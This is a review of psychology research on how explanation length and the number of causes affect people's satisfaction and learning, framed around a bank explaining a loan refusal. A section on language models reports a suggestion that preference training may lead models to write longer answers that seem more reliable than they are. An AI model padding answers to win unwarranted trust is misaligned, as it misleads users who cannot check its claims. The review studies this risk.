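Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 per cent of people have a cold and 1 per cent have both allergies and a virus, and that 2 per cent of people with colds have both symptoms, against 80 per cent of those with allergies and a virus. The cold is 10 times as common, but people with allergies and a virus are 40 times as likely to have both symptoms. Dividing 40 by 10 shows that, for someone with both symptoms, allergies and a virus are four times as probable as a cold.

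People seldom have such figures. Johnson and colleagues propose that people use two opposing rules of thumb, called opponent heuristics. People take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts.

They tested the two rules separately on 80 people recruited online, leaving out nine who failed memory checks. The puzzles resembled Treda's, with elves, centaurs and mermaids alongside the aliens, but said only that each disease "can" cause its symptoms. Some people judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have the one disease or the other two. Their answers averaged −2.19 on a scale from −5 (one disease) to 5 (two diseases). Other people judged which kind of elf was more likely to develop both symptoms, and their answers averaged 1.41. People therefore favored the one-disease explanation when judging the prior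 probability in Bayes' theorem, but the two-disease explanation when judging the likelihood.

The account predicts that people should favour one cause less strongly when causes are unreliable, because fit is then in doubt. In a second study, the average preference for the single disease fell from 3.81 points out of 5 when diseases always caused their symptoms to 3.00, 2.50 and 2.48 as the diseases became less reliable causes. Johnson and colleagues had chosen the percentages so that the two explanations fitted almost equally well each time. In a third study, people divided 100 per cent among explanations with one, two and three causes. They gave the single cause an average of 68 per cent when told that diseases "always" caused symptoms, and 63 per cent when told "sometimes". In both studies, people still favoured the single cause on average when causes were unreliable.

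Two more studies found that people prefer simple explanations more strongly for physical events than for social ones. Credit decisions are not clearly physical or social. A scoring model, like a machine, produces the same output for the same inputs, but an applicant may think that people at the bank decided to refuse her.

The half of the account that says people treat complexity as a sign of fit is in some doubt. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) used very similar scenarios and questions, but unexpectedly found that people thought the simple explanation fitted the facts better, the opposite of Johnson and colleagues' result. The supplementary materials for *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability* describe a further study to find out whether small differences in wording were responsible. If they were, the effect may depend too much on wording to be of much use to a designer.

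### What people leave out of the comparison

Someone who says that a clock runs slow "because of worn gears" might mean that the gears are the only problem, or might be leaving open whether there are others. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo argue that people evaluate explanations as if other causes were left open, even when the wording rules them out, and that this produces much of the preference for explanations with fewer causes.

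Their example is a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause only the slowness, and a winding malfunction causes only the skipping. Each explanation explicitly ruled out the remaining faults. One was misplaced spring-plugs alone, and the other was worn gears and a winding malfunction without misplaced spring-plugs. If the faults are independent, the probabilities of these explanations depend heavily on how common each fault is.

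| Explanation | Each fault affects 20% of clocks | Each fault affects 80% of clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Spring-plugs only | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% |
| Gears and winding only | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% |

The single fault is four times as probable as the pair when faults are rare, but the pair is four times as probable when faults are common, because a clock with only the single fault must be free of two common ones. Someone who ignored the absent faults would compare 80 per cent with 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) and still choose the single fault.

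Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave 291 people puzzles of this kind. If people took account of the absent faults, their preference should have been just as strong when faults were common as when they were rare, but reversed. On a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers favour the single fault, the average was 1.84 when faults were rare and 1.13 when they were common. Among the 96 people whose answers to this question allowed a comparison, 43 per cent favoured the single fault in both cases and only 14 per cent switched correctly.

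Other factors could produce the same pattern, so Vrantsidis and Lombrozo changed the puzzle to make people account for absent causes as well as present ones. In one story, a factory has used exactly four ounces of oil. Machine A takes four ounces, and machines B and C take two each. Anyone who thinks that A needed a refill has to assume that B and C didn't, or the total would be wrong. The bias towards the single cause shrank in stories like this.

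Lombrozo's original participants look worse under the stricter reading, in which "Tritchet's syndrome" means that disease and no other. When the pair of common diseases was ten times as probable as Tritchet's syndrome, about 97 per cent of the aliens had at least one of the two, so the pair was about 290 times as probable as Tritchet's syndrome alone. Her students probably didn't read it that way, but the wording allowed it.

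### Efficiency and ease

Claudia Sehl, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman offered a different account in *Doing things efficiently* (*Cognitive Psychology*, 2024). They suggest that people like simple explanations for the same reason they like simple ways of getting things done. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reprints their summary of seven experiments with 2,820 people.

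Rost quotes some of the questions in *BRAIN LESSONS*, a blog post for trial lawyers. In one, Gozo flies turn purple if they eat both alion and balion, or if they eat calion. Some people chose the more appealing explanation of why a fly was purple, and others chose the more appealing way to turn one purple. Both groups preferred calion. When Sehl and her colleagues gave figures for how common or reliable the causes were, the preference often weakened or reversed for both explanations and methods. In one of the puzzles, ancon turns a rock purple 90 per cent of the time, bancon makes it rough 90 per cent of the time, and cancon does both 65 per cent of the time. If ancon and bancon work independently, using both produces a rough purple rock 81 per cent of the time, which is a good practical reason to choose them over cancon.

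The parallel is suggestive, but people may make the two judgements for different reasons. They might want a reliable method because they want a purple rock, and a reliable cause because it is more likely to be the true one. The university's press release is titled *Simplicity is key to understanding and achieving goals*, although participants judged how appealing the options were. Verma and colleagues also presented a preference as understanding.

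The preprint *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports two studies with 766 people. Participants relied on simplicity more when their goal was to be accurate than when it was to be efficient. Those who used it were slower and more often right, and they generally combined it with the probabilities. These results and those of Sehl and her colleagues could both be right, because the preprint uses "efficiency" for the effort of judging an explanation, while Sehl uses it for how many causes it takes to produce an outcome. The preprint is evidence against the idea that people choose simple explanations mainly to save mental effort.

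Another preprint, *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, questions whether the number of causes matters. When people estimated how probable the explanations were before seeing the evidence, they showed no bias towards simplicity and instead erred towards complexity because of arithmetic mistakes. This conflicts with the findings of both Lombrozo and Johnson and colleagues. Once people knew the evidence, they sometimes favoured the simple explanation, but this bias disappeared when the experimenters described the complex explanation more accessibly, or after people had seen several similar scenarios. The number of causes was the same throughout, so the preprint suggests that people had been favouring whichever explanation was easier to process.

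Two causes were harder to take in than one only until they were described better or people got used to them. This bears more directly on understanding than a preference for few causes does, but it gives designers less reason to cut causes. Results from invented diseases may not carry over to loans, and Zemla and colleagues found a preference for complex explanations in 2017. Still, a bank that worries about giving Alice a list of five changes could try describing them more clearly before it drops any.

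## Ratings of short and long explanations

In the puzzles about alien diseases, people chose between diagnoses only a few words long. Alice will get one explanation from her bank, perhaps a paragraph long, and will have to judge whether it is any good. Psychologists have studied judgements like hers by asking people to rate how good or satisfying whole explanations are. People usually rate longer explanations higher, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for fewer causes.

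### Answers from Reddit

In 2017, Zemla and colleagues reported that people preferred complex explanations. They took the explanations from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people answer each other's questions in plain terms. They picked eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy, with three answers to each. The 235 participants each read one of the 24 answers, rated how good an explanation it was, and then rated it on 20 other qualities.

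Answers that people found more complex got higher quality ratings (R = .49, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), though the researchers had expected lower ones. Ratings also rose with the number of words (R = .60) and with the number of root causes (R = .64), which the researchers counted by diagramming the causal claims in each answer. Pacer and Lombrozo's participants, who were diagnosing aliens, had preferred explanations with fewer root causes.

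People also found longer answers more articulate. Once Zemla and colleagues controlled for articulation, word count no longer predicted quality. The effect of root causes shrank less but also fell just short of statistical significance. It is difficult to separate these three correlated qualities with only 24 answers. People may like long answers for their length, or because good explainers also tend to write more.

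People rated answers with rarer words and worse scores on standard readability formulas as more articulate, although readability had no clear relation to quality. They gave lower ratings to answers that seemed to have gaps (R = −.65). But answers that spelled out more steps between a root cause and its effect were rated no higher than others, so designers can't assume that adding steps will make an explanation feel complete.

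In a second experiment, Zemla and colleagues controlled the text more tightly. One of their six questions was why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fines. A third combined the two. Each of 90 people read one version for each question.

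For all six questions, people rated the joined answer above the average of its two parts, and 75 of the 90 people gave joined answers higher ratings overall. The joined answer had a smaller advantage over the better of its two parts, which was clear for three questions, borderline for one and absent for two. Most joined answers seemed to give more reasons than people had said beforehand that a good answer should include, but no joined answer was rated below either of its parts.

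The joined answers reused the same sentences, so better writing can't explain their success. But they had both more words and more causes, so the experiment doesn't show whether people preferred the extra length or the extra causes.

Zemla and colleagues think people want enough causes to make the event seem inevitable, just as Alice's credit score and debts made the refusal less surprising than her income alone did. In Lombrozo's puzzles, every possible diagnosis made the symptoms certain, so people could only compare how probable the diagnoses were. Readers of a Reddit answer, by contrast, tend to accept its causes as true and consider whether they are enough to explain the event.

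Taking causes for granted can mislead readers. The claim that Chinese people were living longer suggested that the death rate was falling, when it had risen slightly since the policy began. The joined answer included this claim and still did better than the average of its parts.

If people want explanations that make an event seem inevitable, they should stop preferring extra causes when those causes don't make the event more probable. A later experiment with 544 adults gives this some support. People favoured one cause over two when explaining two independent effects, as with Treda's symptoms, but favoured two causes over one when either was enough to produce a single effect. That preference for two causes sometimes reversed when the researchers specified how common the causes were and how likely they were to produce the effect, and matched the explanations on both.

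Alice's refusal is a single event with several contributing causes, and the bank already knows them. Her case is therefore closer to the Reddit questions than to Treda's symptoms, so she would probably rate an explanation with several causes above one with a single cause.

### Words that add nothing

The longer answers about China contained more information. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested whether people also prefer longer explanations when the extra words are useless. An earlier study by Weisberg and others had found that people were more satisfied with explanations of psychological findings that mentioned the brain, even when the brain was irrelevant to the argument. But the sentences about the brain also made the explanations longer, so people might have been responding to length.

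To separate the effect of length from that of neuroscience, Weisberg and colleagues wrote eight explanations for each of four findings, such as babies' ability to do simple arithmetic. Each explanation was either good or circular, long or short, and with or without irrelevant neuroscience. To make the long versions without neuroscience, they added psychological wording that contributed nothing. Participants rated how satisfying the explanations were on a scale from −3 to 3. The study's groups add up to 381 people, although its abstract gives 322.

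| What varied | Higher average | Lower average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Good: 0.58 | Circular: −0.13 | 0.71 |
| Neuroscience | With: 0.34 | Without: 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Length | Long: 0.34 | Short: 0.12 | 0.22 |

Adding length and adding neuroscience each independently raised people's satisfaction with an explanation. Padding raised satisfaction almost a third as much as replacing a circular explanation with a real one. This is the cleanest evidence that people like length for its own sake, because the padding contained no information that could have helped them understand the findings better.

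However, the effect was small and uneven. When the four findings were considered separately, only one showed a clear benefit from length. Women rated the long explanations at 0.38 and the short ones at −0.03, while men rated them about the same. The researchers could not explain this difference.

Extra words can also lower a rating. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from 887 biology and biochemistry students at the University of Göttingen, collected between 2008 and 2022. Each student read one explanation of the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know what they know. Some versions opened with an irrelevant sentence about brain scans. On a scale from −2 to 2, a good explanation averaged 0.83 without that sentence and 0.28 with it,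 while a circular explanation scored about zero either way. The results varied a lot from year to year, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 ratings.

Väth and colleagues then ran an online study using explanations of 18 findings. Its 430 participants ranged from people who hadn't finished high school to neuroscience professors. The irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged only 0.89, and circular ones, which merely restated the result, averaged 0.20. Even some experts rated circular explanations highly. Neither study varied length separately from neuroscience, so they don't test Weisberg and colleagues' result for padding. They do show that an extra sentence doesn't always raise ratings and that its effect depends on the reader.

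Other attempts to reproduce the appeal of irrelevant science have had mixed results. Väth and colleagues cite Bennett and McLaughlin's analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 people, which found that neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople. A related 2016 study found that people prefer explanations with irrelevant information from a more basic science. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one failed attempt to replicate that study. The attempt also found no clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, so it may have been a weak test.

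Alice probably knows as little about credit models as most people know about the brain. If she reacts like the less expert readers, a bank could make its letter more satisfying to her by adding a sentence about its "advanced statistical methods", even though the sentence would not help her understand why she was refused.

### Matching the explanation to the event

Lombrozo's participants preferred simple explanations, while Zemla and colleagues' participants preferred complex ones. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer (2020) suggested that both results arise because people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. An alien having two symptoms, as in Lombrozo's study, is a simpler event than the growth of China's population, as in Zemla and colleagues' study.

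They tested this idea in four studies. In one story, Friedman University has had a great year. The simple version mentions one success, such as entering a national top twenty for the first time. The complex version adds that 90 per cent of graduating students have a job or a place at graduate school, and that new students have excellent school grades.

In the first study, 286 people predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would be, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their predictions averaged 5.59 for complex events and 4.95 for simple ones. In the second, 201 people wrote their own explanations, using about 31 words for complex events and 26 for simple ones. Independent raters judged the explanations of complex events to be more complex. People gave about the same number of causes for both, averaging 1.29 for complex events and 1.26 for simple ones.

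People therefore matched complexity mostly by elaborating on a cause, not by adding causes. The raters' judgements of complexity correlated much more strongly with word count (.87) than with the number of causes (.45). Someone who asks for a "simple" explanation may want fewer words, and a program that removes features from a counterfactual won't necessarily shorten the explanation.

The third study is the most relevant to Alice because 523 people read explanations and rated how satisfied they were. Lim and Oppenheimer chose the explanations from those people had written in the second study, taking some from each level of complexity. For each extra point of explanation complexity on a ten-point scale, satisfaction rose by 0.52 points when the event was complex and by 0.24 when it was simple.

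The difference between those slopes supports matching, but both slopes are positive. If people wanted simple explanations for simple events, their satisfaction should have fallen as explanations of simple events became more complex. It could have fallen for the most complex explanations, which a straight line would not show, but the overall trend was upwards. Lim and Oppenheimer accept that people generally preferred complexity, in addition to any preference for matching, and call this study's support for matching modest. Since nearly all the explanations gave one or two causes, the study is also further evidence that people like elaboration when the number of causes stays about the same.

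Longer stories might have prompted people to expect longer explanations. In the fourth study, Lim and Oppenheimer therefore gave 253 people stories with two details each, either both good news, both bad news or one of each. People thought mixed news needed a more complex explanation than news that was all good or all bad (5.67 compared with 5.15 on the nine-point scale), so story length can't be the whole reason.

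Lim and Oppenheimer couldn't establish why people prefer explanations that match the complexity of the event. They tested the account by Johnson and colleagues, in which people treat simplicity as a cue to probability and complexity as a cue to fit, but several studies gave results they couldn't interpret. A bank also can't use matching to decide how much to write, because it and Alice may disagree about how complex the event is. Her refusal is one of thousands the bank issues that day, but she may see it as the end of a plan to buy a house.

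People who see a false explanation as complex can also be more likely to believe it. In *The Compelling Complexity of Conspiracy Theories*, Marsh, Coachys and Kleinberg gave 192 people conspiracy theories and factual accounts of events such as the death of Princess Diana. Participants rated the conspiracy theories as slightly more complex (45.7 out of 100, compared with 41.1). Those who found the conspiracy theories more complex also found them more believable (r = .45). For factual accounts, the correlation was weakly negative and could have been due to chance. If some people had just given high ratings to everything, the factual accounts would have shown the same positive correlation. The pattern held in a second experiment, which used invented theories and gave both kinds of account the same number of elements.

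A correlation between complexity and belief suggests that an explanation doesn't have to be simple to be convincing. It can't show that complexity made anyone believe a theory, since believers may just notice more of its details.

### Answers from language models

A language model can easily lengthen an answer, and many people who use one can't check the answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how length affects people's confidence in that situation. In the experiment that varied length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with answers from a model and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed.

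The answers came in three lengths. Long answers had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, stated only the answer and a confidence level. Each length included answers expressing low, medium and high confidence.

People were more confident in long answers than in short ones, and more confident in short answers than in those without reasons. To find out whether the extra confidence was justified, Steyvers and colleagues used a measure called the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a person gives more confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one:

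AUC = (pairs in which the correct answer got more confidence) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

Suppose someone reports 90, 70 and 60 per cent confidence in three correct answers, and 80 and 50 per cent in two wrong ones. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, and the correct answer got more confidence in four of them, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. Random confidence ratings would give 0.5 on average.

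Long answers made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average score on this was 0.54 with long answers and 0.57 with answers that gave no reasons. The data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one.

The participants had little knowledge that could help them answer the multiple-choice questions. After reading GPT-3.5's answers, they got 51 per cent of the questions right, compared with the model's 52 per cent. Participants who rated themselves as more knowledgeable were not clearly better at judging the model's answers, although people who know a subject might still benefit more from a long answer because they could spot a mistake in the reasoning.

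A few words about uncertainty did help. People were less confident in answers that began with "I am not sure." When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may make this problem worse, because companies adjust language models towards the answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A model may therefore learn to write answers long enough to seem more reliable than they are. Newer models are right more often, so confidence in them is more often justified, but that doesn't help anyone recognise the wrong answers.

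People don't always like longer explanations in this setting. Some models produce a reasoning trace, a long run of intermediate text, before they answer. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed four groups of 25 people answers to five questions about facts in a passage. Along with the answers, each group saw either the raw trace from DeepSeek R1, a summary of fewer than 100 words, or one of two other kinds of explanation.

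People rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 out of 5 for the raw traces and 4.55 for the summaries. They rated their frustration at 4.58 for the traces and 2.04 for the summaries. The difference in mental demand was smaller, at 4.65 for the traces and 2.87 for the summaries, and with so few people it could have been due to chance.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that compact versions improve comprehension. But participants only reported how well they had understood, and were not tested. Another model had also rewritten the material for clarity, so the summaries differed from the traces in more than length. The dislike of raw traces doesn't contradict the preference for longer explanations in the other studies, because a raw trace is text that the model produces while working towards an answer and isn't written to explain anything.

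Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, went further by asking people whether the answers were right. The problems came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants, five groups of 25 high school graduates, knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

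One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw the full trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The shares of wrong answers that people accepted are calculated from the precision and recall that Palod and colleagues report.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
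| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues found that, compared with seeing only the answer, seeing the full trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 2. People judged as accurately with the full trace as with arguments on both sides. These results are more favourable to the full trace than the paper's description of traces as persuasive but not informative. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so a gap of six or seven points in accuracy could easily be chance.

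The comparison between the full trace and its summary is the study's closest thing to a test of length. People who saw the full trace accepted more answers and were, if anything, slightly more accurate. If summaries helped people understand, as Bhambri and colleagues' participants thought, we might have expected the people who saw them to do better here. But the problems in this study were much harder, so the two results may both be correct. Participants rated traces and summaries as the least helpful explanations for understanding how the model reached its answer, even though the people who saw full traces judged the answers as well as any other group.

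### Effort and expertise

Steyvers and colleagues suspect that people may like uninformative words because, when they can't assess an explanation's content, they judge it by superficial cues such as its length. They note that scientists similarly find longer peer reviews more persuasive and informative, even when the reviews contain the same information.

The Reddit answers offer some evidence that people take length and complexity as signs of expertise. People who thought an answer was complex also tended to think an expert had written it (R = .55), and answers that seemed expert got higher quality ratings. But word count and the number of root causes still predicted quality ratings when Zemla and colleagues controlled for perceived expertise, so apparent expertise can't be the only reason people liked longer answers.

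It can be reasonable to treat length as a sign of effort or knowledge when a person writes the explanation, but it isn't a safe inference when a program does. A person who knows nothing about credit scoring would struggle to fill a page on it, and a loan officer who writes Alice a full page has at least spent time on her case.

Ratings have some value, since people in most of these studies preferred real explanations to circular ones. A bank that wants to know whether applicants will be content with its letters should ask them for ratings. But *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that people's sense of having understood is often unrelated to whether an explanation is accurate, so Alice could give a top rating to a letter that left her with the wrong idea of why the bank refused her.

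## Tests of learning from short and long texts

Alice's bank would have to test her to find out whether she understood its letter. For decades, psychologists and education researchers have given people short or long versions of textbook chapters, software manuals and medical forms, then asked them questions about the contents. Researchers who design explanations of models seldom cite this work, although it bears more directly on their claim than ratings do.

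In most of these experiments, people learned at least as much from the shorter text. But the shorter texts usually kept every main point, whereas a program that shortens a five-feature counterfactual to one feature omits the other four.

### Chapters and summaries

*A comparison of texts and their summaries* (Reder and Anderson, 1980) compared college textbook chapters with summaries of their main points that were about a fifth as long. People who had studied the summaries did better on questions about the main points after 20 minutes, a week and 6 to 12 months. They also did better on questions that required them to combine facts and found it easier to learn new, related material, which is evidence that the summaries helped understanding as well as memory.

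The summaries kept their advantage even when Reder and Anderson underlined the main points in the chapters, which suggests that chapter readers weren't simply failing to notice which points were the main ones. In a 1982 follow-up, the researchers gave people equal time on the main points, and the details still hurt learning.

Two features of this early work favoured the summaries. The main points were not always worded the same way in both versions, so the summaries might have been better written as well as shorter. The experimenters also controlled the reading time, so someone with a long chapter couldn't spend longer on it.

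Psychologists at Kent State University later avoided both problems. They made short versions of passages from psychology textbooks by keeping the sentences that stated main ideas and deleting those that described, illustrated or explained them. Students read at their own pace and took tests two days later.

| Passage and how students read it | Words in long and short versions | Students compared | Memory for main ideas |
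|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or language, on screen | 1,078 and 185, or 1,119 and 200 | 107 | About equal |
| Memory, on screen | 1,078 and 185 | 66 | Short version ahead, but possibly by chance |
| Memory, on paper with a highlighter | 1,078 and 185 | 71 | About equal |
| Hearing, on screen | 837 and 192 | 132 | Short version ahead |
| Hearing, one sentence at a time | 837 and 192 | 97 | Short version ahead |

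Researchers often express such differences as Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary:

d = (average with short text − average with long text) / standard deviation

In the last experiment, d was 0.65 when students explained how hearing works in their own words and 0.48 when they answered short questions. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.65 means that the average reader of the short text outscored about 74 per cent of those who read the long one.

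The long versions also took more time. On screen, students spent 7.6 minutes on the long passage about memory and 3.5 minutes on the short one. On paper, the times were 10.9 and 6.3 minutes. Even where memory was equal, students with the short version could have used the saved time to study something else.

The results for comprehension were less favourable to short texts. After the passage about memory, students also answered questions meant to test whether they had understood the main ideas. Across three experiments, those who had read the long version scored 0.20 standard deviations higher, though the difference could have been chance (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.46). The difference was larger, at 0.53, when students read on paper and could take notes. The comprehension questions were not very reliable, and in the first experiment on hearing they were useless, because students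 who had read the passage scored no higher than students who hadn't. Still, the support these experiments give to short texts comes from the memory results, and they don't show that cutting explanatory sentences improves understanding.

The extra sentences didn't help people remember, even though someone who remembers an example may be able to recover the idea it illustrates. The researchers suspected that students paid less attention to the main ideas when other sentences surrounded them. To test this, they showed students the passage about hearing, one sentence at a time, and recorded how long they spent on each sentence. In both experiments, students with the long version spent less time on the main ideas, with differences of more than one standard deviation.

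Students had trouble partly because they couldn't tell which sentences mattered. In a small pilot, 15 students highlighted what they thought were the main ideas in the long passage. They marked 67 per cent of the main ideas and 18 per cent of the other sentences. The passage had three times as many other sentences as main ideas, so nearly half of what they highlighted was detail.

But these tests covered only ideas that appeared in both versions, so students earned no marks for anything else they learned from the longer passage. That is fair if a teacher has already decided what students need to learn, as a textbook author usually has. What Alice needs to learn about a credit decision depends on what she wants to do next. If the bank decides in advance to test her only on her income, it will conclude that a letter about her income is enough.

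### Lessons and software manuals

Cutting a text can also change what kind of text it is. In *When Less Is More*, Mayer and colleagues (1996) gave college students a lesson on how lightning forms. One version was a summary consisting of a simple illustration and a short caption for each main step. Students who received the summary did at least as well as students who received the full text of about 600 words, both at recalling the steps and at applying what they had learned to new problems, such as how to make lightning less intense.

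The summary lost its advantage when the researchers removed either the captions or the illustrations, and it became less effective when they added words. So brevity alone didn't produce the result. Captions without illustrations are shorter, but readers have to imagine how the parts fit together.

IBM made the best-known attempt to help people learn by cutting text. In the 1980s, office workers were struggling to learn word processors from long manuals. One flipped through a manual and remarked, "This is just information." The workers skipped sections, tried procedures that a preview had only mentioned, and then couldn't work out what had gone wrong.

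For *The Minimal Manual* (1987), Carroll, Smith-Kerker and colleagues wrote a 45-page replacement for a commercial manual that was more than four times as long. They cut the introduction, previews, reviews, repetition, practice drills, index and troubleshooting appendix. Nineteen people with office experience then spent up to three working days learning the system, ten with the short manual and nine with the commercial one. They worked in a simulated office, where they answered telephones, typed memos and could call a help line. At intervals, they had to create, revise and print documents.

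People with the short manual needed 40 per cent less time to learn and completed 2.7 times as many parts of the tasks. The second figure overstates the short manual's advantage, because some people with the commercial manual ran out of time before they reached the advanced tasks. On the three basic tasks, those with the short manual completed 50 per cent more and were more than twice as efficient when the researchers took time into account.

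The manuals differed in so many ways that it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from length. People using the short manual wrote their first letter after seven pages, while those using the commercial manual didn't create a document until page 70. The short manual also used ordinary words, set open-ended exercises and explained how to recover from common mistakes. Carroll and colleagues themselves asked which parts of the design had produced the improvement.

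They also had to add some material after testing early drafts. Learners couldn't understand why a document needed a name before it existed, so the researchers added almost half a page to explain, including a comparison with naming a baby before it is born. They added several sentences about the Cancel key, which did something else unless people also held down the Code key. They had originally hoped that people would discover document revision for themselves, but they ended up teaching it in smaller steps.

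The commercial manual had four times as many pages as the short one, but it left out something beginners needed. People often typed the wrong name for a diskette, which left the machine waiting for a diskette that didn't exist. The commercial manual never explained how to recover from this, so a beginner using it could get stuck where a beginner with the short manual would not.

Other researchers have repeated the basic result with different software. *Designing Minimal Computer Manuals from Scratch* describes a short manual for e-mail on Unix, an operating system that people used by typing commands. It had about 13 per cent as many pages as the commercial manual. In a test with 30 novices, people with the short manual learned 30 per cent faster, used the system more effectively and were better at individual tasks. The manual tested was the seventh version. The designers had consulted experts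 about what to include and watched novices use earlier drafts, so they knew which omissions caused trouble, which an algorithm that minimises the number of changed features does not.

*What kind of minimal instruction manual is the most effective* (1987) comes closer to isolating the effect of length. It compares four manuals for a word processor. A skeletal manual stated only the essentials, a lengthy one added nonessential explanations and descriptions, and a third added practice to the skeletal version. The fourth left out some of the essentials so that people had to infer them, and it produced the best learning, especially on realistic tasks.

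This result seems to support leaving even important things out of an explanation, but it may not apply to Alice's letter. A person learning a word processor can press a key to check a guess, while Alice can't check what she infers from a short letter until she applies again.

### Irrelevant details and missing steps

Writers often add surprising facts to keep people interested. Education researchers call these facts "seductive details" when they are interesting but irrelevant to what the reader is supposed to learn. For example, a lesson on how lightning forms might include stories about people struck by lightning. The irrelevant sentences about the brain that made explanations more satisfying are similar, though their appeal comes more from science than from drama.

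Seductive details generally make people learn less. In a 2012 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many experiments, Rey found that they reduced how much people remembered by 0.30 standard deviations and how well they applied it to new problems by 0.48. In a later meta-analysis with more than 7,000 learners, Sundararajan and Adesope found an overall reduction in learning of 0.33 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average person who learned without the details would do better than about 63 per cent of those who learned with them.

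The position of the details affects how much harm they do. Harp and Mayer reported in 1998 that stories about lightning reduced learning more when they came at the start of a lesson than at the end. They argued that people who began with the stories used them to organise everything that followed, and so read a lesson about the causes of lightning as if it were about its dangers. People can therefore learn different amounts from two texts of the same length.

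Seductive details may not harm learners who have attention to spare. Park and colleagues (2011) gave high school students a biology lesson with or without such details, as either written text or narration. Students who heard the narration with the details did best. The researchers suggested that the details made the lesson more interesting, and that students who could look at the pictures while listening had enough capacity left to benefit. This is one study against a large literature, but it is a reason to doubt that every irrelevant sentence does harm.

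A bank could apply the main finding by cutting an opening paragraph about its history or award-winning technology, though Alice might enjoy the letter less. Factors that affected the decision, such as her credit score, are not seductive details.

Details that a designer considers inessential can also be useful for a particular purpose. In 1986, Reder, Charney and Morgan tested manuals for a personal computer and found that examples showing how to type commands helped people finish tasks faster, but extra explanation of basic concepts did not. Both additions made the manual longer. The examples helped because they supplied details that people needed to type commands correctly and that a general description leaves out. For Alice, "your debt is too high" resembles the general description, and "reducing your debt by $2,000 would have been enough, together with these other changes" resembles the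 example.

Missing steps are harder to study than irrelevant details because a step that one reader needs may be obvious to another. To study missing steps, researchers had to measure what readers already knew.

### Readers with different knowledge

In 1996, McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues reported two experiments in which students read science texts. In the first, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text. They learned more from versions with clearer overall organisation and more explanation. In the second, students read one of four versions of a text about heart disease, and the researchers also tested their prior knowledge of the subject.

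The researchers had made some versions fuller by connecting the ideas better. They replaced unclear pronouns with nouns, added words such as "because", explained unfamiliar terms, and inserted headings and sentences that related each paragraph to the main topic. An invented example shows the difference:

- **With a gap:** "The valve leaks. The heart becomes larger."
- **Connected:** "The valve leaks, so some of the blood flows backwards. The heart has to pump this blood again, and over time the extra work makes it larger."

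The connected version is nearly four times as long. A reader can get the same information from the version with a gap only if they already know what a heart valve does and how extra work affects muscle.

Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the connected text, while those who knew more did better on some tests after reading the text with gaps. They did better at making inferences, solving problems and sorting key words into groups, but not at recalling the text or answering questions about what it stated directly.

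The pattern fits Walter Kintsch's theory of reading, in which people process a text about one sentence at a time and carry only a few ideas forward to the next. If the new sentence shares an idea with those they have kept, they can connect the two. Otherwise they have to search their memory for a connection or supply one themselves. Readers form a mental representation of the text with two levels. The textbase represents what the text states. The situation model combines the text with what the reader already knows, and people rely on it to answer questions that the text doesn't answer directly.

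A reader who knows how hearts work can infer the link between the leaking valve and the enlarged heart. The effort connects the new facts to her existing knowledge, which strengthens the situation model. If the text states the link, she may read passively and learn less. A reader without that knowledge can't infer the link, so she ends up with two separate facts.

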